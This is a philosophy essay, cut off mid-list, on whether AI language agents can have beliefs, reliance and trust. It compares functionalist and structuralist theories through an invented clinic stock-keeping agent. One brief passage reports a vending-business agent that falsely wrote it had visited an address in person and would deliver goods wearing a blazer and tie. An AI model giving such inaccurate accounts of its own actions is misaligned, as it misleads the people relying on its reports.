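# Functionalism and structuralism about belief, reliance and trust, and whether AI systems can have these attitudes

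## The question and one example

Functionalism and structuralism are rival views about what makes a state of a person, an animal or a machine count as belief, reliance or trust. Functionalists think it depends only on what the state does. Structuralists think the machinery behind the state must also resemble the machinery behind human or animal attitudes. Functionalism developed in the mid-twentieth century, and its non-human examples were mostly imaginary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Functionalism* (2004) still explains the doctrine with the pains of hypothetical Martians and androids. The debate now has a real example in language models. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, much of the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only on the most permissive theories, whereas language models might qualify on a wider range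 of theories.

Most of what follows uses one invented example. A small clinic uses an AI agent to keep its vaccine in stock. A nurse messages the agent that twelve vials remain in the refrigerator, and the agent writes this in its notes. When the doctor asks about the stock, the agent replies that twelve vials remain. It orders no more because twelve will last the week.

Does the agent believe that twelve vials remain? Does it rely on the nurse's report? Does it trust the nurse?

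The clinic's staff would probably say yes readily to the first two, and perhaps to the third. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel considers a very similar case involving a nursing robot and some pills in the second drawer on the left. He expects people to find it convenient and tempting to talk this way, whatever the truth about the robot's inner life. But people also say that a thermostat thinks the room is cold, and few of them mean it literally.

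### What the agent is

At the centre of the agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using a large network of simple units. Numbers called weights set the strengths of the connections between these units. Developers train the model by having it predict missing tokens in an enormous body of human writing and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Then, as Shevlin describes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), they adjust the model further so that it can hold a conversation and follow the norms they have chosen. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. When the model receives the nurse's message, the network produces a pattern of activity, called activations, which depends on the current text and serves only to process it. The model uses these activations to compute a probability for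 each token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, building the reply one token at a time. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, a limit called its context window. If the nurse's message drops out of the window and nobody has saved it elsewhere, it can have no further effect.

A bare language model could therefore answer the doctor, but it could not place an order, and by the next day it would have no record of the nurse's message. A language agent is a language model connected to stored memory, plans and tools, so that it can act over time. In the clinic, whenever the model runs, ordinary software gives it the agent's notes, the instruction to keep the clinic supplied, and descriptions of its two tools, one for sending messages and one for ordering. All of this goes into the context window. When the model writes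 an order, the software carries it out and feeds the result back as more text. Such agents exist. Shevlin recounts how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, put one in charge of a real vending business in its offices. It managed the accounts badly. It also wrote that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is a reason for caution with the clinic agent too, because what an agent writes may have no connection with anything it does or can do.

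### Attitudes, roles and mechanisms

Most contemporary philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the pattern as "S A that P", where S is whoever has the attitude, A is the attitude and P is a sentence that expresses the proposition. The nurse believes that twelve vials remain, and the doctor, who has not heard from her yet, hopes that twelve vials remain. They have different attitudes to the same proposition. The nurse can believe this without thinking about the vials, as she does at lunch while talking about something else.

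Reliance and trust fit the pattern less neatly. To rely on something is to treat it as settled when thinking and acting, and philosophers dispute whether this is an attitude or a kind of action. Trust is an attitude toward another party, here the nurse, and on most accounts it involves more than reliance, such as expecting good will or commitment from her. The agent might believe the nurse's report and rely on it without trusting her, much as one can rely on a railway timetable without trusting it.

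What makes the nurse's state a belief and the doctor's only a hope? A widely accepted answer is its functional role: what typically causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into inputs, outputs and internal processing. Beliefs typically come from evidence, and they typically lead to behaviour that would satisfy the believer's desires if the beliefs were true. Internally, a belief serves as a fixed point to argue from.

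The clinic agent has something that fits each of these parts of the role. The nurse's message caused the entry in its notes. The entry led to the answer the doctor received and, together with the instruction to keep the clinic supplied, to the decision not to order. The entry can also combine with other information. If the doctor wrote that fifteen patients were coming tomorrow for one vial each, the agent would work out that the clinic was three short, and order more. The agent does lack the path from perception to belief, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the causal relations that philosophers treat as characteristic of belief. For example, someone looks at a red shirt in good light and comes to believe that it is red. The agent never looks into the refrigerator and has only the nurse's word. This alone can hardly disqualify it, since people also believe many things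 because someone told them, and the doctor hasn't looked either. But under a theory that made perception essential to belief, the agent's entry would not count as a belief.

A mechanism is the set of parts and interactions through which a state comes to play its role. The cognitive scientist David Marr gave a well-known way of distinguishing role from mechanism, which Shevlin applies to language models. One can describe an information-processing system by its purpose, by the procedure that achieves the purpose, or by the physical material that carries out the procedure. Shevlin's example is the human sense of temperature. Its purpose is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold. The procedure compares the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and it is carried out by nerve cells running from the skin through the spinal cord to the brain. Roughly, the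 purpose corresponds to the functional role, and the procedure and physical material correspond to the mechanism.

The nurse and the agent look alike when described by purpose, since both keep track of the stock, but they do so in almost entirely different ways. The nurse saw the vials, and her memory of the count depends on her nerve cells. The agent's count is stored as text in a file, and while the model processes that text, something in the activations presumably corresponds to the count. The count can't be stored in the weights, because training ended before the nurse opened the refrigerator.

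### Where the two views part

Functionalism and structuralism disagree about whether being a belief depends more on what a state does or on how it is built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a hard drive and a streptococcal bacterium. A hard drive can be plastic or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it takes in and gives back data as a computer requires. A bacterium is a streptococcus, arguably, because of its shape or internal structure, and its effects on a particular occasion matter little.

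Functionalism is the view that a state counts as belief, reliance or trust because of its functional role, whatever realizes that role. Structuralism is the view that the state must also be produced by mechanisms similar to those that produce such states in humans or animals.

Suppose that a functionalist and a structuralist study the clinic agent for a year and agree about everything it has done and would do. If the nurse corrected the count to two, the agent would change its notes and order more. If a second nurse reported a different number, it would ask for a recount. The functionalist thinks that these are the things a belief about the stock does, and so concludes that the agent believes that twelve vials remain. The structuralist accepts the whole record but asks what produced the behaviour. If it was produced by a network trained to predict text, working from a file that other software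 pastes into its input, and if nothing in that process resembles how people or animals form and keep beliefs, the structuralist concludes that the agent has no belief about the vials. Watching the agent for another year would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about its behaviour.

Neither verdict follows from its theory alone. A functionalist would deny the belief if part of the role were missing, for instance if the agent wrote "twelve" in its notes and then ignored them when placing its orders. A structuralist could grant the belief if research on the activations found processes similar enough to those in brains. Structuralists can disagree about how similar the processes must be, and in what respects.

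In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar asks whether the detailed inner workings of a mind must resemble those of an evolved human brain, or whether it is enough that the same inputs lead to the same outputs. He describes a robot whose artificial brain matches a human brain in its inputs and outputs but gets from one to the other by very different processes. He favours the view that the robot has the same beliefs as the human. According to what he calls mainstream functionalism, which he takes to be the dominant view, we should deny or at least doubt that the robot has a mind. People called functionalists therefore disagree about this case, because some of them count much of the inner processing as part of a mental state's functional role. Pelczar also describes a more restrictive view, which he calls organicism and ascribes to the philosopher Ned Block, that only a biological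 organism could have a mind comparable to a human one.

Experiments on behaviour have the same limit. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models behave coherently enough for us to predict their behaviour well by attributing beliefs to them, which was not clearly true of early models. It also concedes that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

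Shevlin takes seriously the worry that the dispute is only about the word "belief". Some everyday mental concepts, which he calls deep, are sensitive to mechanism. His main example is mental imagery. People with aphantasia report little or no imagery, yet they do well at tasks for which most people use images, such as rotating an object in the mind. We say that they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Other concepts, which he calls shallow, are fairly insensitive to mechanism, and Shevlin counts belief and desire among these. He compares the verbs "swim" and "fly". We say that an aeroplane flies but not that a submarine swims, and this difference in usage has no bearing on fluid mechanics. The imagery example shows that applying a mental concept can require a particular mechanism. Functionalists and structuralists disagree about whether this is true of belief,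 and a structuralist may reject Shevlin's classification of belief as shallow, since it is a judgement about usage.

Still, the answer affects more than how we use words. If the agent told the doctor that twelve vials remained when only two did, the doctor would want to know whether it had lied or made a mistake. Lying, as ordinarily understood, requires asserting something one does not believe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* points out that MASK, a test of lying in language models, explicitly presupposes that the models have beliefs their statements can be checked against.

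"Structuralism" is not an established name in this debate, and the sense defined above is unrelated to the schools of that name in psychology, linguistics and mathematics. In *The Postulates of a Structural Psychology* (1898), Titchener wanted experimenters to break consciousness down into its elements, chiefly sensations and feelings, before they turned to functional psychology, his name for the study of what mental processes are for. Structural linguists treat a language as a system in which each element gets its identity from its relations to the rest. In mathematics, the word means nearly the opposite of what it means here. Mathematical structuralists hold that what matters about numbers is how they relate to one another, whatever their inner nature, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Structuralism* likens this view to functionalism about the mind.

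### Questions to keep apart

Whether the agent believes anything is a different question from whether it is conscious. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* explains that computational functionalists think the right computations are sufficient for consciousness, while biological naturalists disagree. Someone can be a functionalist about belief without being a computational functionalist about consciousness. Psychologists speak of unconscious attitudes and biases, and Shevlin adds that researchers who study animal behaviour explain what insects do in psychological terms without first deciding whether insects feel anything. Some philosophers, however, hold that belief requires conscious experience.

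Intelligence is how well a system solves problems, and high intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. A chess computer can beat every human player without settling whether it believes that its queen is in danger. Human infants would run a clinic's stockroom badly, but most of the theories of belief surveyed in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science allow that infants have beliefs. Better performance by the clinic agent would be evidence that it fills more of the role of belief, but a structuralist could not learn from it what sort of mechanism produced that performance.

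There is also a large literature on whether people should trust AI systems. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports broad agreement that people rely on artifacts as much as on other people, but no such agreement that people trust artifacts. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that if trust requires the right motives in the trusted party, AI systems are not proper objects of trust, because they have no good will towards patients and no motivation to act in patients' interests. In the clinic, these arguments bear on the doctor's attitude to the agent. The nurse is plainly someone it makes sense to trust, so the question in her case is whether the agent is capable of trusting her.

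## Functionalism and how finely a role is described

To decide whether the clinic agent believes that twelve vials remain, a functionalist must first describe the role that belief plays. Philosophers have described this role in several ways, and a system can count as a believer under one description but not another.

The first functionalists wanted to repair behaviourism. Logical behaviourists held that a statement about someone's mind is a statement about how she is disposed to behave. Believing it will rain, for example, might be a disposition to take an umbrella when leaving the house. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of Gene, who believes it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. A behaviourist can reply that Gene would take the umbrella if he wanted to stay dry, but wanting is also a mental state. If she explains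 wanting to stay dry as another disposition to take umbrellas, she has to add that the person believes it will rain, which makes her definitions of believing and wanting circular.

### Putnam's machine tables

In papers of the 1960s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed that we think of mental states as like the states of a computer. A simple computer can be described completely by a machine table. Each line of the table specifies what output the machine produces, and which state it goes into, when it receives a given input in a given state. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. In its first state, a dime brings out a Coke, while a nickel only moves the machine into its second state. In the second state, a nickel brings out a Coke, a dime brings out a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the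 machine to the first state. The table doesn't specify what the two states consist of, so they could be positions of a gear or voltages in a circuit.

No functionalist thinks that the Coke machine wants a dime. Putnam's hypothesis was that a creature with a mind has a far larger table, which gives probabilities for what happens next, and that each of its mental states is a state in that table. This avoids the circularity in behaviourism, because the table specifies all the states together.

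A machine, however, is in only one of its table states at a time, and that state covers everything about its condition. When the nurse believes that twelve vials remain, she also wants her lunch and remembers her sister's birthday. If her belief were her total state, the doctor could not share it without also wanting lunch and remembering the birthday. Yet people who differ in many other ways often share beliefs. Block and Jerry Fodor open *What Psychological States Are Not* (1972) by observing that, to the best of our knowledge, separate organisms are often in the same type of psychological state. Most functionalists now define mental states by a different method, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1972.

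### Lewis's method on a toy theory

Lewis adapted a technique of the logician Frank Ramsey for defining several terms of a theory at once. Suppose that our whole theory of the mind consists of two sentences:

- Seeing rain causes the belief that it is raining.
- The belief that it is raining, together with the desire to stay dry, causes taking an umbrella.

The theory contains an input, seeing rain, and an output, taking an umbrella. Both must be described in physical terms, such as light from the rain reaching the eyes and a hand closing on the handle. Block quotes the philosopher David Armstrong, who argued that if "behaviour" already meant behaviour with a mind behind it, the definition would presuppose what it was meant to explain.

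Now replace the belief with the variable x and the desire with the variable y, and join the two sentences into the claim that such states exist:

∃x ∃y (seeing rain causes x, and x together with y causes taking an umbrella)

This is the theory's Ramsey sentence. The symbol ∃ means "there is", so the sentence means that there are two states which stand in these causal relations to rain, to umbrellas and to each other. It contains no mental words. We can then define each state by its place in the pattern:

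- Someone believes that it is raining if and only if there are states x and y such that seeing rain causes x, x together with y causes taking an umbrella, and she is in x.
- Someone desires to stay dry if and only if there are states x and y that fit the same description, and she is in y.

Gene's case is no longer a problem, because he is in x but not in y and so leaves the umbrella at home. The definitions also aren't circular, since neither uses the word "belief" or "desire" to explain the other.

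The toy theory is much too thin, however. Having a free hand could serve as y, since people who see rain and have a free hand often pick up an umbrella. An automatic umbrella stand would also fit the theory. If a damp sensor closes a circuit and, when the power is on, a motor lifts an umbrella out, the closed circuit would be a belief and the power supply a desire. Block makes the same point about pain. A simple machine with artificial skin, a brow to wrinkle and a recording of "ouch" could satisfy a two-line theory of pain without feeling anything.

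Lewis would include everything that is common knowledge about belief and desire. For example, someone who believes that it is raining usually says so if asked, and is surprised to find the street dry. Each sentence that we add to the theory rules out some of the false matches, and the umbrella stand is among the first to be ruled out. This view is called analytic or common-sense functionalism, and Armstrong also held a version of it. Its supporters regard the definitions as an analysis of what we already mean by "belief". They can include more than what comes to mind at once, because patient questioning can bring out more of what people know about the mind.

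Armstrong and Lewis originally took the definitions to pick out whatever state plays the role, which in human beings is presumably a brain state. The definitions can also be read as saying that believing is the more abstract property of having some state that plays the role. If the clinic agent's entry plays the role, the agent has a belief on either reading. But on the first reading its belief and the nurse's are different states, one electronic and one neural, while on the second they share the same property. Functionalists who want different creatures to have literally the same beliefs tend to prefer the second reading. The first makes it easier to understand how a belief moves an arm, because the brain state physically causes the movement.

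### Roles taken from psychology

Psychofunctionalists such as Fodor take the role from the empirical science of human or animal minds instead of from common sense. Block also puts Putnam in this camp, because Putnam offered his theory as a scientific hypothesis and not as an account of what words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the approach with Fodor's example of memory traces. To explain forgetting, a psychologist may suppose that traces in memory decay, and that stress or emotion affects the decay in particular ways. A brain process counts as trace decay because it does what the theory requires, and its chemistry matters only so far as it makes this possible.

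A scientific theory can use facts that common sense lacks, and can discard states for which there is no evidence, such as buyer's regret. Psychofunctionalists may also describe inputs and outputs as signals in nerve cells, where a common-sense functionalist would speak of nearby objects and moving limbs. But if the best psychology included nothing much like belief, a theory built on it would no longer seem to be about belief.

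A role described only by what goes on inside the believer does not determine what the belief is about. Block points out that a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of you would not remember your bar mitzvah, because it never had one. Similarly, two copies of the clinic agent in different towns might receive identical messages and write identical notes about different refrigerators. Block sets the problem aside by restricting functionalism to states that depend only on conditions within the person. For the clinic agent, the role could instead include a causal link, through the nurse's message, to these particular vials.

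### The argument from multiple realizability

The best-known argument for functionalism starts from the claim that very different physical states can realize the same mental state. Its original target was the identity theory, according to which each type of mental state is a type of brain state. It runs as follows:

1. If a type of mental state is a type of brain state, every creature that has the mental state has that type of brain state.
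2. Creatures without that type of brain state could have the mental state.
3. So the mental state is not that type of brain state.
4. What these creatures have in common with us is a state that plays the same role.
5. So a state is a mental state of that type because of its role.

The third line follows strictly from the first two. The step from the fourth to the fifth is weaker, because creatures that share a role might also share something else that matters more.

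In 1980 Lewis supported the second premise with the example of a Martian that has no nerve cells and whose mind works by hydraulics. When you pinch the Martian's skin, small cavities in its feet fill with fluid, which makes it groan and try to make you stop, as pain does in us. Lewis thought it obvious that the Martian is in pain. Similarly, if the sight of rain fills some of the Martian's cavities, and the filled cavities lead it to fetch an umbrella when it wants to stay dry, it seems to believe that it is raining. Lewis still kept the identity theory, concluding that pain is one physical state in human beings and another in Martians.

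The second premise requires creatures that share no relevant physical property with us, and a difference in material is not enough to establish this. Block notes that wood and metal have different microscopic structures but can have the same temperature, because their molecules can have the same average kinetic energy. He finds it very hard even to imagine a physical property that all the possible realizations of a machine table would share, and he leaves it to the identity theorist to suggest one.

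Putnam argued from real animals as well as imaginary beings. He thought that an octopus can be in pain or hungry although its brain is very unlike a mammal's, and he regarded it as "overwhelmingly probable" that different creatures realize some of the same psychological states differently. This is an empirical claim about biology, and a number of critics have doubted it since the late 1990s. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides their objections into doubts about how common multiple realization is and whether we should expect to find more of it.

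William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely learn about human brains by studying those of other species, and identify corresponding areas partly by what the areas do. This practice would be odd if different species realized the same psychological functions in quite different ways. They also accused philosophers of describing mental states in less detail than brain states when comparing them across species. We call both a person and an octopus "hungry" although they seek and eat food in very different ways, but we treat their brain states as different kinds because of differences that may be no greater.

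Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro add that many supposed examples are not multiple realization at all. In Shapiro's example, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal is irrelevant. A corkscrew with two levers and one that a waiter pulls by hand do the same job in different ways, so they count as two realizations. By this test, the nurse and the clinic agent would be a case of multiple realization if both believed that twelve vials remain, because they keep track of the number so differently. But using the agent as evidence for multiple realization requires first deciding that it has the belief.

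Functionalists can reply that the second premise is about what is possible, so a shortage of examples on Earth does not show that Lewis's Martian is impossible. This reply defends common-sense functionalism better than it defends Putnam's bet, and it works only if a hydraulic system could do everything the role requires.

The complaint about levels of detail is harder to answer. A functionalist can defend the broad use of "hungry" by saying that it helps us predict what both people and octopuses will do. An identity theorist can respond by describing brains more broadly too, until the human and octopus brain states match. But a broad description of a brain area often describes what the area does, which is close to what the functionalist wanted. Both sides then have to say how much detail a description of a mental state should contain.

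### Block's dilemma

Block argues that functionalists cannot describe mental states' roles at the right level of detail. He thinks that a broad description makes functionalism "liberal", meaning that it attributes mental states to things that lack them, and a narrow one makes it "chauvinist", meaning that it denies them to things that have them.

Block argues against broad roles with a thought experiment about the nation of China. A humanlike body has radio equipment in place of a brain, and each of a billion people in China has a two-way radio and one line of a machine table that describes you. Satellites display the current state to everyone. When the display shows the state on a person's line and the body sends the signal on that line, that person sends back the specified signal and changes the display. For an hour, the whole arrangement has your machine table. If mental states are machine-table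 states, it also has your mental states, which Block finds hard to believe.

One reply is that a billion people would be far too few. Every combination of a state and an input needs its own line in the table and someone to carry it out. Sayan (1987) reports in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* that Paul and Patricia Churchland calculated that adequately representing the mind's complexity would take at least 10 to the power of 30 million people. Block, however, says that he needs only the possibility of such a system, and a system too large to build may still be possible in that sense.

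Block's nation of China example casts much less doubt on belief than on feeling. His main worry is that there may be nothing it is like to be the system, so that it could not feel pain. He points out that two people might react alike while red things look to one of them as green things look to the other. It is hard to describe a parallel case in which one person believes that p is true and q is false, the other believes the reverse, and no circumstance would ever reveal the difference. Block also allows that a system of little men could remember something, provided that they carried out the processes of human psychology. If one of them put a sentence-like object into storage, and the best theory of memory identified remembering with storing such objects, we would have reason to say that the system remembered. So a functionalist could accept everything Block says about pain and still hold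 that the nation of China has beliefs.

Block has another reason for doubt, which does extend to belief. His system winces because its designers built it to copy someone who winces, and the design explains the wincing better than pain does. He proposes that if our only reason to think a system has a mind is that somebody built it to be functionally equivalent to us, then differences between its inner processing and ours are reasons to doubt that it has one. Much of what the clinic agent writes resembles human writing because its developers trained it to predict human writing, so the principle gives us some reason to doubt that the agent has beliefs. It gives us less reason to doubt the beliefs we attribute to the agent to explain how it handles the stock. No human text contained this morning's count, and we have to mention the entry in the agent's notes to explain why it ordered nothing.

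Liberalism gets worse if a theory doesn't specify what the inputs and outputs are, and requires only that a system's inputs, states and outputs stand in the same pattern as ours. Block imagines a rich sheik who gains control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its flows of credit and debt to match the pattern of his own mind. Such a theory would imply that the economy of Bolivia believes what the sheik believes, which few people would accept.

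A functionalist who specifies inputs and outputs to rule this out risks chauvinism. Definitions that mention arms and legs exclude intelligent snakes. The first line of our toy theory excludes the clinic agent, because the agent sees no rain and has no hand to close on an umbrella. That seems an unfair reason to exclude it, and one could count messages as inputs and orders as outputs. But Block doubts that any list of inputs and outputs is general enough to cover every creature with a mind and specific enough to exclude Bolivia.

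Psychofunctionalists face the same charge over the processing between inputs and outputs. Block imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, read their novels and study their scientific journals. Then psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, Martians have from birth what we learn, and they store answers that we compute afresh to save memory. If believing requires the processes of human psychology, these Martians believe nothing, not even the scientific results they publish. Block calls this crude human chauvinism, though he admits that on some ways of filling in the story there might be no fact of the matter.

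Of the ways to escape the dilemma, Block takes universal psychology most seriously. This would be a science of all creatures with minds. If it found laws that covered both humans and Martians, psychofunctionalists could use those laws to specify the roles of mental states. Its practitioners would first have to decide which creatures to study. Block thinks they might start from ordinary judgements and refine them, as other sciences have done. They might end up with a family of belief-like states instead of a single kind. He sees no way of knowing whether such a science is possible.

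Some functionalists accept one side of the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many psychofunctionalists think that only creatures psychologically like us should count as having our mental states. Pelczar argues instead that, for cognitive states such as belief, only inputs and outputs matter. In one argument, he says that natural selection favoured our brains chiefly because they made our bodies behave in useful ways, and affected their inner wiring mainly as a means to this. If selection chiefly favoured our cognitive traits, he concludes, those traits must consist in the relation between the brain's inputs and outputs. He concedes that a critic could say cognition also depends on how the brain produces behaviour, but answers that nobody has given a good reason to add that requirement. A critic might reply that natural selection also favoured hearts because they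 move blood, yet physiologists still distinguish a heart from a pump that does the same work.

### Martians and notebooks

Mark Sprevak argues that if functionalists describe mental roles broadly enough for Martians to have minds, then things outside the head can be part of a human mind. He starts from a well-known case by Andy Clark and David Chalmers. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, whereas another person would recall it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked, and that the notebook entry was part of his mind.

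Sprevak asks us to imagine a Martian that stores its memories as ink marks inside its head and reads them. A functionalist who accepts that hydraulic Martians have mental states can hardly make an exception for this one because it uses ink. Otto's notebook plays the same role as the Martian's ink marks, and the only obvious difference is that the notebook is outside his skin. If only role matters, the notebook is part of Otto's mind despite its location.

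Clark and Chalmers might have welcomed this conclusion, but Sprevak thinks it makes too many things count as beliefs. Clark and Chalmers had suggested further conditions on Otto's entries, for instance that Otto consulted them regularly and had accepted them in the past. But a Martian might be born with ink marks it has never read or accepted, and we could still count what they record among its beliefs. By the same standard, a book you own and have never opened could contain some of your beliefs. Sprevak finds this absurd and concludes that we should give up functionalism.

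In *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, Wadham rejects the first step. He argues that common-sense functionalism does not have the consequence Clark drew from it, and that Clark assumed something about the nature of mental kinds that the functionalists he relied on would deny. He also criticizes Sprevak's attempt to reduce the argument to absurdity.

*Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* contains a different reply, which distinguishes having some psychological state from having belief in particular. A functionalist can define human belief partly by its relations to consciousness and deliberate judgement, and still allow that Martians have psychological states of their own, related to one another in their own way. The entries in Otto's notebook might then not be beliefs, because they do not interact with the rest of his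 mind as human beliefs do. They also do not interact with the states of any Martian.

The clinic agent resembles Otto, since its count sits in a file outside the model. Suppose the clinic also keeps a paper log on the refrigerator door, and the nurse, who is bad with numbers, checks it before she answers any question about stock. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *AI Wellbeing* that sentences in a language agent's memory are beliefs of the agent's. If the entry in the file is such a belief, we need some reason to deny that the entry in the log is a belief of the nurse's. One reason might be that the agent always has its file available, while the nurse has to walk to the refrigerator. That is a real difference in role, but to include it we need a finer description of the role than the one that counted the ink-reading Martian as having beliefs. And if we exclude the log because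 it lacks the connections that human beliefs have to consciousness and judgement, the agent's entry may well lack them too. The agent might then have a psychological state that does for it some of what belief does for us, without having a belief.

### Cao and the full role of a neuron

Functionalists usually assume that many kinds of material could play a given role. Rosa Cao disputes this in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She starts from the point that a function limits which materials can perform it, and that more demanding functions leave fewer options. For example, a bread knife can be made of steel or ceramic, but a knife of the same shape made of butter will not cut bread.

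Cao argues that the past forty years of neuroscience have shown that brain activity involves much more than neurons firing or staying silent. It also depends on chemical signals, on timing and place, and on cells that change their own structure as they work. The usual story about replacing the brain with electronics treats a neuron as a switch, and almost anything can be a switch. If the other processes are also part of what the brain does for the mind, an artificial replacement would have to reproduce them too. It might need materials so similar to living tissue that Putnam's bet on multiple realization would no longer look safe.

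Cao comes close to Block's view that biology matters, but argues from within functionalism. According to Pelczar, Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function, while Cao thinks it contributes functions that nothing else can perform.

Her argument shows more about neurons than about belief. It excludes the clinic agent only if the chemical and structural activities of neurons are part of the role of belief itself, and a common-sense functionalist will say that they are not. We can understand that the nurse believes twelve vials remain without knowing anything about brain chemistry. A psychofunctionalist, who takes the role of belief from science, cannot dismiss the argument so quickly. If the science of memory turned out to need those neural details to explain how people form, keep and lose beliefs, they would be part of the role.

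### Two roles for the clinic agent

Here is a coarse, Lewis-style role for the belief that twelve vials remain. There are states x and y such that a report of twelve vials causes x, x causes the answer "twelve" when someone asks about the stock, and x together with y causes an order if twelve will not last the week. A system believes that twelve vials remain if it is in x. In the clinic agent, x is the entry in its notes and y is the instruction to keep the clinic supplied, so the agent believes that twelve vials remain.

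A plain stock-control program also fills this role. A clerk types in the number of items in stock, the program displays it on request, and a rule places an order when the number falls below the week's needs. Anyone who attributes the attitude to the agent because it fills this role must also attribute it to the program.

A fine role might include details from research on human memory. People tend to forget a number they don't use, and they confuse it with similar numbers they learned at about the same time. Each time they recall it, it becomes easier to recall again. Suppose a state must behave in these ways to be the belief that twelve vials remain. The entry in the agent's notes stays exactly the same until someone or something edits it, and reading it does not strengthen it. The model may sometimes confuse the number with another one in a long text, and an experiment could show how closely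 its mistakes resemble ours. But the fine role also requires fading and strengthening, so on this role the agent does not believe that twelve vials remain.

The fine role also excludes a person whose extraordinary memory never loses a number, though she clearly has beliefs. So the role needs loosening. One could return to the coarse role and add only the condition that x must combine with whatever else the system learns. The agent can combine the count with the doctor's news of fifteen patients, while the stock-control program cannot use such news. This role therefore admits the nurse, the woman with the extraordinary memory and the clinic agent, and it excludes the program. It may be the most reasonable of the three. But the reason for adding no further conditions came from our judgements about particular cases rather than from functionalism, and someone who started out more doubtful about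 the agent could add a condition that excludes it.

The more finely the role is described, the closer functionalism comes to structuralism. Block describes a strict equivalence between two systems, which requires them to give the same outputs for the same inputs and to produce those outputs by the same combination of processes. A psychofunctionalist who requires this for belief will study how the agent stores and retrieves the count, just as a structuralist would, and both will deny the belief if the processes are too unlike the nurse's. They might still disagree about an electronic system that reproduced all the nurse's psychological processes. The psychofunctionalist would have to accept it as a believer, while a structuralist could still require living cells. If Cao is right about how much those processes depend on their material, such a system may be impossible to build.

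## Structuralism and the kinds of similarity it requires

A structuralist who says the clinic agent's mechanism is too unlike the nurse's for the agent to have beliefs has to say in what respect the mechanisms differ. Any two things are alike in some ways. The agent and the nurse both depend on electrical signals and large networks of simple units, and both learned much of what they can do from other people's words. Philosophers who require more than the right role have proposed at least four further requirements. A believer might need to be made of the same material as a brain, to process information by the same steps, to have beliefs in the same format, or to have the same kind of history.

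A system can have some of these similarities without the others. A perfect electronic simulation of the nurse's brain would process information as she does, but in a different material. A cell-for-cell copy of her that came into being by chance this afternoon would have her material, processing and format, but none of her history. People often conflate these similarities. Someone who dismisses the agent as a statistical program that runs on chips and learned everything from text is objecting to its processing, its material and its history all at once.

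### Material

In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, believed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Two days later Block posted a reply, which Pelczar quotes. It pointed out that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again, and called it foolish to suppose that this doesn't matter. Pelczar takes Block to mean that we can attribute a mind only to something whose organs signal in this way. Neither LaMDA nor the clinic agent has such organs.

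This argument from known cases is weaker for belief than for sentience. The systems we are sure about also breathe and grew from a single cell, yet few people would make either a condition on having a mind. We therefore need some reason to think that electrochemical signalling contributes something. Block can say that caution about sentience is wise because nobody knows what produces it, but we have a fairly good idea of what belief does, and nothing on the usual list obviously requires a neurotransmitter. Cao's argument about neurons would supply such a reason, but it makes chemistry matter because of what chemistry does. Block's remark was about sentience, and his earlier concession that a system of little men could remember something suggests that he would not extend it to every mental state.

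Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, extended a requirement of this sort to belief. He argued that running a program is never enough for understanding or belief, because a program only rearranges symbols, and that brains have minds because of the causal powers of their biology. He thought that simulating thinking on a computer doesn't produce thinking, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet. He allowed that materials other than nerve cells might have the same powers, and considered this an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But he never identified these powers, so we can't check whether a new material has them.

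On Searle's view, no improvement to the clinic agent's software could give it beliefs, though different hardware conceivably might. If belief requires electrochemical signalling itself, even an exact electronic simulation of the nurse's brain would believe nothing about the vials, and there would be no point in studying the agent's activations to find out whether it has beliefs. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, object that writing the physical material into the definition of a mental capacity makes it logically impossible for a silicon computer to have that capacity, so a question that seemed empirical is settled by definition. Someone who thinks the material matters would have to argue from evidence about what it contributes.

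### Architecture and Block's lookup table

A system's processing architecture is the arrangement of steps by which it gets from inputs to outputs. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), defended the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it. Two systems could agree in everything they do, and in everything they would do under other circumstances, and only one of them might be intelligent. His example is a machine that holds typed conversations. With the doctor at the keyboard, it works like this:

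1. The programmers fix a length for the conversation, say one hour. Only finitely many conversations can take place in that time.
2. They write out all of them, and keep those in which the machine's side would sound sensible to an ordinary person.
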